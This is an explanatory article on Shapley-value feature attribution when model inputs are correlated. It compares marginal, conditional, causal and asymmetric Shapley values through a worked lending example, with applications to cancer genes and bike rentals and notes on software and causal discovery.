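# Explaining predictions from correlated inputs: causal and collinearity-robust alternatives to standard Shapley values

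## Shapley-value attribution and the problem of correlated inputs

Feature attribution explains the output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a number, called an attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to a prediction or to the model's predictions overall. A feature is one of the model's input variables, such as an applicant's income. Many attribution techniques use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The best-known software for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which dates from 2017.

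Shapley-value attribution is fairly uncontroversial when features vary independently, but real features rarely do. Income is correlated with schooling, for example, and blood pressure with age. When two inputs carry overlapping information, there is more than one defensible way to split the credit between them. If the features are strongly correlated, which statisticians call collinearity, the split depends on a modelling choice that most users of the software never see. Researchers have proposed remedies that use a causal diagram, use the measured correlations, or average explanations over many trained models.

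### What an attribution is for

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) introduces attribution with the example of a lender that may have to explain why it rejected a loan applicant. The attributions show how much each feature influenced that decision. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives two reasons for wanting such explanations. Users need grounds for trusting a complex model, and European data-protection law can oblige a model's developers to explain it to the people exposed to its automated decisions.

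Some people who ask for an attribution have little interest in the model itself. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what to change so that this particular bank will approve the loan. The biologist trains a model on gene-expression data to find out which genes govern the response to a drug, and would accept a different model that predicted equally well. When features are correlated, the applicant's question about the bank's model and the biologist's question about the world can have different answers.

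An attribution for a single prediction is local. Averaging the absolute values of each feature's local attributions over many people gives a global ranking of the features. The biologist would take a ranking like this to the laboratory.

### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed his value in 1953. Some players cooperate and earn a joint payoff; how much of it should each of them get? The starting point is a function v that gives, for every coalition S (every subset of the n players), the payoff that the coalition would earn by itself. Player i's share is then

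φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S: the payoff with i on board, less the payoff without.

If the players enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely, the fraction in front of it is the probability that the members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after. There are n! possible orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them meet this condition, where |S| is the number of players in S. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. For three players, Aas and colleagues give weights of one third for entering an empty room, one sixth for joining each of the other players alone, and one third for arriving last. For two players, both weights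 are ½.

Shapley values explain a prediction by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. The value function v(S) is then the expected output when only the features in S are known. It equals the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction for this person when all of them are.

The case for the formula rests on four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total being divided, which here is the difference between this prediction and the average one. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires a feature's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in each game, so explaining the average of two models gives the same result as averaging their explanations.

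Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some team T takes part, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives everyone outside T zero, while symmetry and efficiency together give each member of T an equal share of the 1. Every possible v is a weighted sum of games like this one, so additivity determines the attributions for every v.

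However, the proof assumes a given v and does not establish which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list many "Shapley values" from the literature, each of which applies the formula correctly to a different v. They regard the uniqueness theorem as meaningless for choosing between these methods, because the results can differ widely for the same prediction.

### SHAP and LIME

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a baseline plus one number per feature. It also showed that within this form, only Shapley values have a particular set of desirable properties.

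An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, about a thousand values for ten features and about a billion for thirty. In practice, SHAP therefore uses shortcuts. The sampling version, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed earlier, adds features in random orders and averages each feature's marginal contributions. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and recovers the attributions as the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. Tree SHAP works on models made of decision trees, whose branching structure allows an exact calculation in reasonable time.

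LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a common alternative to Shapley values, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the input in question and reports the coefficients. Aas and colleagues point out that LIME also compares the prediction with a different average. If a model predicts a driver's chance of a crash, Shapley values explain how the prediction differs from the average for all licence holders, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers.

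### Filling in the missing features

A model trained on schooling and income needs both to make a prediction. To find the value of knowing schooling alone, we still have to give the model an income, and there are two main conventions for choosing it.

The marginal value function draws the missing features from the data at large, without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ].

Here f is the model, xₛ is the applicant's values for the features in S, X₋ₛ is a random draw of all the other features, and E is the average over such draws. Software estimates this average by taking a background sample of records, overwriting the columns in S with the applicant's values, running the model on each altered record and averaging the outputs. The missing features come together from one record, so they keep their correlations with each other, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) makes explicit, but lose their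 link with the known features. A cruder variant, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) lists as "joint-marginal", draws each missing feature separately and so also breaks the correlations among the missing features.

The conditional value function draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ].

This is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values on S.

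A small lending model, used as the standard example throughout, shows the difference. It adds numbers to a two-feature case from *Causal Shapley Values* by Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020). The features, schooling (X₁) and income (X₂), are each Gaussian (bell-curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model uses only income, so f = x₂. The applicant scores 1 on both features. The prediction is therefore 1 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves one unit of credit to divide between the features.

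Because the variables are Gaussian, people whose schooling is x₁ have an average income of 0.8 × x₁, which is 0.8 for this applicant.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| schooling only | 0 | 0.8 |
| income only | 1 | 1 |
| schooling and income | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in a single cell. With two features there are two orders of arrival, so each attribution is the plain average of two marginal contributions. The marginal Shapley values are

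- schooling: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0
- income: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

and the conditional Shapley values are

- schooling: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4
- income: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6.

Each pair of values sums to 1, as efficiency requires, and both pairs are correct. Under the conditional function, schooling raises the expected score by 0.8 if it is added first, because it is a good predictor of income. If income is already known, schooling adds 0, so its Shapley value is the average of the two cases, 0.4.

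If the correlation is zero, schooling gives no information about the other inputs, the 0.8 in the table becomes 0, and the columns match. For any model with independent features, it makes no difference whether the missing features are drawn conditional on the known ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, again at an input of 1 on every feature. With independent features that average zero, both value functions give 1, 2 and 3. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal values stay the same, but the correlation pulls the conditional values for those two features towards each other, to 2.4 and 2.6.

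"SHAP values" in an article may be either marginal or conditional, and the version a user gets depends on the package and sometimes on its release. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation, but they assumed independent features to make the computation manageable, which turned it into the marginal one. Aas and colleagues kept the conditional definition and estimated it without that assumption. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version was the right quantity all along. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used open-source packages compute the marginal version. Tree SHAP offers a choice between marginal values and a "path-dependent" version, which uses the training data's route through the trees and captures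 part of the dependence among features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of Tree SHAP default to marginal values. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as the standard one and sets marginal values aside.

### Unrealistic inputs and unread features

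Critics of marginal values object that they are computed partly from unrealistic inputs. To find the value of knowing schooling, the software holds schooling at 1 and pairs it with incomes from the whole population. About 16 in every 100 of those incomes lie more than one standard deviation below average, but only about 1 in 740 people with that much schooling earns so little. This doesn't cause a problem for the lending model, because f = x₂ is a straight line and behaves the same way everywhere. A flexible model, however, has almost no training data in that region, so its output there may be close to arbitrary, and that output still goes into the average. Researchers call such inputs "off-manifold" or "out-of-distribution".

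Janzing and colleagues consider an extreme case in which two features are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. Suppose that model A returns x₁, model B returns x₂, and model C returns the product x₁x₂. The three models give identical predictions on every record that can occur. At the input (1, 1), though, the marginal Shapley values are ½ and 0 for A, 0 and ½ for B, and ¼ and ¼ for C. All of the difference comes from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. An engineer auditing the three programs may want attributions that distinguish them, but someone who cares about predictions for real people may find the difference bizarre.

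Conditional values give ¼ and ¼ for all three models, which raises the opposite objection that x₂ gets half the credit in Model A even though the model does not use it. In the lending example, schooling gets 0.4, although deleting the schooling column would not change any decision. The result is odder still for an applicant with schooling of 1 and exactly average income. The prediction is 0, the same as the average, and both marginal values are 0. The conditional values are 0.4 for schooling and −0.4 for income, as if good schooling had offset lower-than-expected income, although the model does not use schooling.

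This would violate the dummy axiom if the axiom applied to the model f. Janzing and colleagues, like Sundararajan and Najmi, trace the puzzle to the difference between f and the game's value function v. Schooling is a dummy in f but not in v, because learning the applicant's schooling moves the conditional v from 0 to 0.8. Shapley's theorem still holds, but its axioms apply to v, whereas most users suppose they apply to f.

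Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional method also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They worry that a fairness auditor who requires a model not to use a certain feature could see a large attribution to that feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

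Chen and colleagues view a similar result more favourably. They trained a model of five-year mortality on American health-survey data, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned credit to body mass index because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. A lender that has dropped a sensitive attribute may likewise still rely on features correlated with it. Conditional attribution can reveal this, though Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis would too.

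Conditional values also pose a practical problem, because the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. With continuous features, the data usually contain nobody else who matches the applicant exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else shares any of the applicant's exact values, conditioning on any non-empty set of features leaves only the applicant, and all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. In the lending example, both features would get 0.5, although the true conditional values are 0.4 and 0.6. The analyst therefore has to smooth the data or assume a shape for the distribution, as Aas and colleagues do with Gaussian and other estimators, and the attributions then depend partly on that assumption. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both value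 functions introduce serious problems. Researchers still disagree about which of them is right, if either, and part of the disagreement is about causation.

### Causes, common causes and interventions

A correlation of 0.8 between schooling and income does not explain why they go together. A causal graph shows one possible explanation. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and the arrows never form a loop. In the lending example, the arrow might run from schooling to income, because education leads to better-paid work, or from income to schooling, if people with money buy more education. There may also be no arrow between them, and instead arrows from family background to both, which would make family background a common cause, or confounder.

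All three graphs can produce exactly the same data on schooling and income. Heskes and colleagues build their comparison on this fact, with several causal stories behind one and the same distribution. One of their examples is obesity and sleep apnea, which might share a genetic predisposition. (Arrows that meet at a variable, making it a "collider", cause a separate kind of trouble.)

An analyst who conditions on schooling of 1 selects the people whose schooling is 1 and averages their incomes, which gives 0.8 whichever graph is true. An intervention instead sets people's schooling to 1 regardless of their circumstances and measures what happens to their incomes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish the two. The expression do(X₁ = 1) sets schooling to 1 from outside, removing every arrow that points into it and keeping the arrows that lead out of it.

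The answer now depends on the causal graph. If schooling causes income, and this effect accounts for the whole correlation, the expected income after the intervention is 0.8. If income causes schooling, it is 0, because changing people's schooling does not change their income. If family background causes both, it is also 0, because changing schooling does not change family background.

One further distinction explains a good deal of confusing vocabulary. It is possible to intervene on a person, by sending them to college, or on a model, by typing a different number into the schooling field. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of a person from the inputs that the algorithm receives. Typing a new number into one field has no effect on the number in the next, whatever the causes of schooling and income in the world. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution,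 which gives

E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. For this reason the shap software calls its marginal values "interventional", and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the marginal value function with a do().

Heskes and colleagues instead apply the do-operator to the person, and call the result "causal" Shapley values because "interventional" was already in use. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also distinguishes the marginal, conditional and interventional distributions, so "interventional" there refers to causes in the world. "Marginal" and "causal" are less ambiguous names, since "interventional" can mean either of two quantities, which in the lending example can differ by as much as 0.8 for the value of knowing schooling.

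### Four meanings of "consistency"

Researchers who want explanations they can rely on often ask for "consistent" ones, and they use the word for at least four different properties.

In Lundberg and Lee's paper, consistency is an axiom that compares two models. If a feature's marginal contribution does not fall for any coalition when the model changes, its attribution must not fall either. Suppose the lender replaces f = x₂ with f = x₂ + 0.3x₁. Schooling (x₁) now adds 0.3 more to every coalition, and its marginal Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.3. Sarpong and Commey note that a common importance score for decision trees, which adds up the improvement from each split, violates this axiom. But the axiom still allows the feature ranking to flip when a lender retrains its model and happens to get one that relies on schooling.

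That flip is a failure of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when researchers retrain the model, resample the data or rerun the method. One measure of stability is the Normalized Movement Rate, which Salih (2024) describes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*. To compute it, researchers remove the top-ranked feature, retrain the model, record how far the remaining features move in the ranking, and repeat.

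Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, prove that the conditional attributions of two models differ by at most twice the largest gap between the models' predictions on the data. Marginal attributions have no such guarantee. Models A and B above make the same predictions on all real records, but their marginal attributions differ by ½. Stability has limited value on its own, since a method that ranked features alphabetically would be perfectly stable but would lack faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes.

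Two explanation methods agree when they give similar results on the same model. Some authors call this consistency, but agreement is the better word. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They caution that if two methods use different value functions, their disagreement reflects that choice and reveals little about the model. In the lending example, one method gives 0 and 1 and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, though neither is in error.

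Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the quantity it is meant to estimate, the estimand, as the sample grows. Aas and colleagues use the word this way when they describe the sampling of coalitions in Kernel SHAP. Consistency in this sense concerns only computation, since a larger sample brings an estimate closer to its estimand without making the estimand the right one. With unlimited samples, a marginal estimator will converge to 0 for schooling and a conditional estimator to 0.4. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, stronger correlation made estimates of conditional values converge more slowly.

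From here on the narrower words apply: "consistency axiom" for Lundberg and Lee's property, and "stability", "agreement" and "convergence" for the others.

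## Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values keep the Shapley formula and change the value function that goes into it. Heskes and colleagues introduced them in 2020. In their version, the value of a coalition S is the average prediction after someone has intervened to give the features in S the applicant's values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ].

The intervention acts on the person, so it affects any missing features caused by those in S, but not the other missing features. All four of Shapley's axioms still hold. Under the dummy axiom, a feature now gets a Shapley value of zero if setting it never changes the average prediction, either directly or through other features.

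### The lending example under three graphs

In the lending example, where f = x₂ and the applicant scores 1 on both features, the causal graph affects the Shapley values only through the coalition value v for schooling alone. This is the expected income after an intervention sets schooling to 1, which is 0.8 if schooling causes income and 0 under the other two graphs.

- If schooling causes income, schooling gets ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4 and income gets ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6.
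- If income causes schooling, or family background causes both, schooling gets 0 and income gets 1.

Conditional Shapley values stay at 0.4 and 0.6 under all three graphs, and marginal values stay at 0 and 1.

It may look as if causal values merely choose between the marginal answer and the conditional one. That happens here only because the model makes no use of schooling. Suppose the lender switches to f = x₂ + 0.3x₁, which gives this applicant a score of 1.3. The formulas that Heskes and colleagues derive for linear models then give:

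| Value function | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.3 | 1 |
| conditional | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| causal, schooling causes income | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| causal, income causes schooling | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| causal, hidden common cause | 0.3 | 1 |

The conditional and causal values now differ even when schooling causes income. A high income is evidence of more schooling, and the conditional value function credits income for that, while the causal one does not because raising someone's income doesn't change their schooling. The ranking changes too, with schooling first only if it causes income and the analyst uses causal values.

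### Direct and indirect effects

An intervention on schooling can affect the score directly, if the model uses schooling, and indirectly, if schooling changes income and the model uses income. Heskes and colleagues separate the direct and indirect effects for every order in which features can be added. Suppose the features in S have already been added and feature i comes next.

The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when xᵢ replaces the random Xᵢ in the model's input while the other missing features keep their distribution under do(Xₛ = xₛ). The indirect effect is the further change when those features respond to the intervention on i and so follow their distribution under do(Xₛ = xₛ, Xᵢ = xᵢ). The two effects add up to i's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so averaging each over all feature orderings splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

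When f = x₂ + 0.3x₁ and schooling is assumed to cause income, schooling has a direct effect of 0.3 whichever feature is added first. If schooling is added first, it also raises income, which adds an indirect effect of 0.8. If income is added first, it is already fixed at 1, so schooling has no indirect effect. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.3 direct and 0.4 indirect, which sum to the 0.7 in the table. With the original model, f = x₂, schooling's 0.4 is entirely indirect.

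This split partly answers the complaint that a feature can get credit even though the model does not use it. An auditor who sees 0 direct and 0.4 indirect can tell that the bank's formula has no schooling term and that schooling matters through something else. Conditional values can be split the same way, but their indirect part includes correlations that intervening on the feature would not produce. Marginal values have no indirect part, since overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged.

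The direct effect still needs careful interpretation. Income's direct effect is 0.6 in this example, even though each extra unit of income always adds one point to the score. This is because schooling comes before income in half of the orders. In those orders, expected income is already 0.8, so the applicant's actual income adds only 0.2.

### Supplying only a partial order

Few analysts could draw a complete causal graph for a real dataset. Even with one, the observed data may not determine the effect of every intervention if some causes are hidden. Heskes and colleagues therefore use a causal chain graph, which requires much less from the user. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. There are no arrows within a group, but the user must specify whether its features are correlated because they share a hidden cause (the group is "confounded") or because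 they act on one another.

The answer decides what an intervention does inside the group. With a hidden common cause, setting one member tells us nothing about the others. With mutual influence, the others respond. For a coalition S, the algorithm goes through the groups from first to last and draws values for the missing members of each:

- in a confounded group, given the features in the earlier groups that act on it
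- in a group with mutual influence, given those features and also the known members of the group itself.

It then runs the model on the completed record, repeats the procedure many times, and averages the outputs. Every step is an ordinary conditional draw from the observed data, so anyone who can estimate conditional Shapley values can also estimate causal ones.

Causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones when all features are in one confounded group, and the conditional ones when all features are in one group with mutual influence. In a sense, both standard choices therefore correspond to extreme causal graphs.

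With this simplification, the user must choose either a hidden common cause or mutual influence for a whole group, and must assume that no hidden cause acts on two different groups. Real correlations often combine causal effects with confounding. Suppose that one unit of schooling raises income by 0.4 and family background accounts for the other 0.4 of the correlation. The true v for schooling is then 0.4 and its causal Shapley value, with f = x₂, is 0.2. A chain graph can only give a Shapley value of 0.4 (schooling before income, or mutual influence) or 0 (income before schooling, or one confounded group).

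Causal Shapley values also use unrealistic inputs. If income causes schooling, the algorithm holds schooling at 1 and pairs it with incomes from the whole population, just as the marginal method does. A flexible model's output on those records is no more trustworthy than it is under the marginal method.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Causal knowledge can also be used to restrict the orders of arrival over which Shapley values are averaged. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over the orders in which every known cause arrives before its effects. This changes the Shapley formula itself. The resulting values still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom, but not necessarily symmetry.

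Asymmetric Shapley values deliberately drop the symmetry axiom. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry identical information, and the axiom requires them to share the credit equally. Frye and colleagues think an analyst might reasonably want to give all the credit to the cause.

If schooling causes income, the only order left in the lending example adds schooling before income. Schooling gets 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and income gets the remaining 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each pair below lists schooling first and income second, for f = x₂.

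| What links schooling and income | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| schooling causes income | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| income causes schooling | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| hidden common cause | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Heskes and colleagues object to the bottom row. With a hidden common cause there is no order to impose, so the asymmetric method uses conditional values and credits schooling for a correlation that it did not cause. One can combine the two ideas by using the do-operator in v and also restricting the orders. The resulting asymmetric causal values are 0.8 and 0.2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the other two.

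When schooling does cause income, it is less clear whether 0.4 or 0.8 is the better answer. The 0.8 is the full effect of intervening on schooling. The 0.4 is the average of that effect and the zero effect of changing schooling once income is fixed. Heskes and colleagues find psychological theories that support each answer. One holds that people judge causes by sampling different possible scenarios, which fits the symmetric average. Another holds that in a chain of events over time, people mostly blame or credit whatever started it.

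Asymmetric values have a further weakness when features interact. Suppose that a model returns 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they match, and that the features are independent, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The average prediction is ½. Knowing one feature leaves it at ½, so the feature added second gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first feature to the second, with an effect of zero, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, even though the model and the data are the same. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each. Heskes and colleagues saw the same change in simulations with trained neural networks, and they recommend asymmetric values only where a clear order in time supports them.

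Frye and colleagues tried their method on American census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. That is a lot, because the model's 85% accuracy is only 9 points higher than always guessing the more common class would achieve. They attribute this to sex predicting marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income. However, the value function still conditions on observed records, so the 3 points would be the same whether sex influenced those features or was merely correlated with them in this sample.

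The order can also place effects before their causes, which is useful for testing fairness. In a simulated university, women applied more often to the more competitive department. Frye and colleagues created one dataset in which gender affected admission only through the choice of department, and another in which men also benefited from referrals not recorded in the data. The gap in admissions between men and women was almost the same in both (62% against 38%, and 64% against 36%). They then placed department before gender, so that gender's value measured only what it added once department was known. This value was close to zero in the fair dataset and clearly positive in the unfair one. Symmetric values were non-zero in both and could not be used to distinguish the two datasets.

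### Genes and tumour stage

A medical application from March 2026 shows how much the order can matter. Researchers often judge the importance of genetic data by adding it to a model that already has clinical variables, and the model often improves less than they hoped. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, argue that this comparison can understate the genes' importance, because part of their effect may run through disease stage, which the clinical model already includes.

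Their data covered 845 people with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other event that ended relapse-free survival. The features were gene-expression measurements and summaries of them, tumour stage, age, gender and the side of the tumour. The researchers trained a type of random forest on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169. They scored it by the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the model correctly picks which of two patients will relapse sooner, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.754 with all the features and 0.731 without any genetic information, which suggests that the genes hardly matter.

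Shapley values can divide the C-index among the features just as they divide a single prediction. Van de Wiel and colleagues did this with the conditional value function, once over all feature orderings and once over only those in which the genes come before tumour stage.

| Share of the C-index above 0.5 | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
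| age, gender and tumour side together | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| total | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Even the symmetric division gives the genes about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the asymmetric one gives them about two thirds. Most of the contrast with the leave-out test therefore comes from sharing credit among correlated features, with a smaller amount from the causal order. That order rests on the biologically plausible assumption that genes influence tumour stage, which the study does not test. Moving any feature earlier in the order gives it credit that would otherwise go to the features after it.

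Van de Wiel and colleagues considered causal Shapley values and decided against them. Causal values would have required them to specify whether the genes and the other variables share a hidden cause or influence one another, and clinical researchers often do not know. Asymmetric Shapley values do not require this distinction, but van de Wiel and colleagues warn readers not to interpret them causally without further assumptions.

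### Bike rentals in Washington

The main demonstration of causal Shapley values uses daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 80% of the days and explained the predictions for the rest. Three of the model's seven features represented time: the number of days since January 2011, to capture the growth of the scheme, and the time of year as a cosine and a sine. The other four were temperature, how warm it felt, wind speed and humidity.

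They put the day count first in the causal order, followed by the two seasonal features and then the four weather features. They treated the seasonal pair as confounded and the weather features as acting on one another. The order is hard to dispute, since the season affects the weather and not the reverse.

Marginal values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values attributed much more of the busy summers and quiet winters to the season, and correspondingly less to temperature. The difference is clearest for two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3. Both were about 13 °C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The marginal explanations were nearly the same for both days. The causal explanations assigned different amounts to season and temperature on each day, because 13 °C is chilly for early October and mild for December. Asymmetric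 values put nearly all the weight on the season.

Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural of the three. They support this with norm theory, the psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a day's bike rentals, and the shift towards season follows from the causal order they assumed. They say that user studies are still needed.

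The seasonal pair also shows that assuming confounding, though convenient, can produce impossible inputs. The cosine and sine describe a single date, so either one nearly determines the other. Once the analyst declares them confounded, the algorithm fixes the cosine and draws the sine without regard to it, which produces pairs that match no real date. Treating the two as one feature would avoid this.

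### Software

The original code for causal Shapley values could only model data as Gaussian. The most complete implementation is now the R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). It offers several other ways to estimate the conditional distributions, including decision trees and a neural network, and it can treat a group of features as one. Python users can call it through a companion library, shaprpy, but they must also install R.

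Three settings determine which kind of Shapley value shapr computes. One lists the groups in causal order, another marks which groups are confounded, and the third restricts the calculation to causally ordered coalitions. If none is set, shapr returns conditional values. Jullum and colleagues reran the bike example and again found that asymmetric values attributed more to the season, while marginal values attributed more to temperature. Asymmetric values were almost the same with and without the do-operator.

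Causal values take longer to compute because the software has to draw the missing features group by group. For the coalition containing only the seasonal cosine, for example, it draws the day count, then the sine given the day count, and then the four weather features given all three. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's tutorial for the package, reports 33 seconds for the causal values of 144 days, using all 128 coalitions and the Gaussian method. Only 20 coalitions respect the causal order, so asymmetric causal values took under 5 seconds, but they took nearly 8 minutes with the neural network. These times are for seven features, and models with very large inputs need a different approach. Some later methods address that problem, and others try to learn the causal order from data so that the user doesn't have to supply it.

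### Does the world's causal graph belong in the explanation?

The main objection to causal Shapley values predates the method and comes from Janzing and colleagues' 2019 argument for marginal values, which distinguishes a model's inputs from the real-world quantities they record. On their view, the causal graph of the world has no bearing on how an algorithm's output depends on its inputs, and the only causal knowledge needed is that inputs cause outputs.

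In the lending example, this gives 0 and 1 under all three graphs. That is right for a programmer checking the bank's code, since no entry in the schooling field changes the score. The analyst also doesn't have to defend a causal graph.

Janzing and colleagues backed the argument with experiments on linear models, in which marginal values came much closer to the true attributions than conditional values did. The experiments add little, however, because the researchers defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a linear model, that is the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could not have come closer.

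Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation but decline to separate the model's inputs from the real-world features they represent. They worry that marginal Shapley values leave out root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts only through other features in the model. The two groups are explaining different things, so this worry doesn't show that the objection is mistaken. Which explanation is useful depends on who wants it.

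In 2020, Chen and colleagues described the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data", and they ran an experiment for each. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

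For the second experiment they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those, and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. They could do about as well with marginal values by switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. That took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

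Neither experiment included causal Shapley values, and the lending example suggests that they would have complicated both conclusions. Suppose a rejected applicant scores −1 on both schooling and income, and the bank's model, f = x₂, uses only income. Her marginal Shapley values are 0 for schooling and −1 for income, so by that account she should ignore schooling and raise her income. But if schooling causes income, raising her schooling to the average would increase her expected income, and therefore her expected score, by 0.8. The LendingClub experiment could not detect this effect because it changed one field at a time and held the others fixed. For an applicant with time to act on the advice, a causal explanation may be more useful than a marginal one, even though her question is about this particular bank.

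The same numbers can describe two genes that share a regulator and have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose only the second gene affects the response to a drug. If the model correctly uses only that gene, conditional values still give 0.4 to the first, and a biologist might waste an experiment on it. Causal values give it 0. But the Lasso could easily have kept the first gene instead, as a proxy for the second. Conditional values would then be 0.6 for the first gene and 0.4 for the second, so the right gene would still get some credit. Causal values would be 1 and 0, giving all the credit to the wrong gene. Causal Shapley values measure how an intervention affects the model's prediction, but a biologist wants to know how it affects the patient, so some researchers have replaced the prediction in v with the real outcome.

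## Causal SHAP: learning the causal graph from data

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values both rely on the analyst's causal knowledge, which is often limited. Causal discovery methods instead try to infer as much of the causal graph as possible from the data.

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley attribution with two established discovery tools. The PC algorithm estimates the causal graph, and IDA estimates the strength of each causal effect. Despite the similar name, the result differs from a causal Shapley value because Causal SHAP also reweights the output of the Shapley formula.

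### How the PC algorithm finds arrows

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables and then proceeds as follows.

1. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, and delete the line if they are.
2. For each remaining pair, test whether the two become independent once one of their neighbours is held fixed. Delete the line if they do, then repeat with two neighbours held fixed, then three, and so on.
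3. Find pairs of unlinked variables with a shared neighbour that was not among the variables held fixed to separate them. Point both lines at that neighbour.
4. Orient any other line for which one direction would create a loop or a new pattern of the kind in step 3.

Suppose the lender also records inheritances, which raise income but have no connection with schooling. Step 1 deletes the line between schooling and inheritance. Both keep their lines to income, so step 3 turns these into arrows pointing at income. If income caused schooling instead, the data would show that people with inheritances tend to have more schooling.

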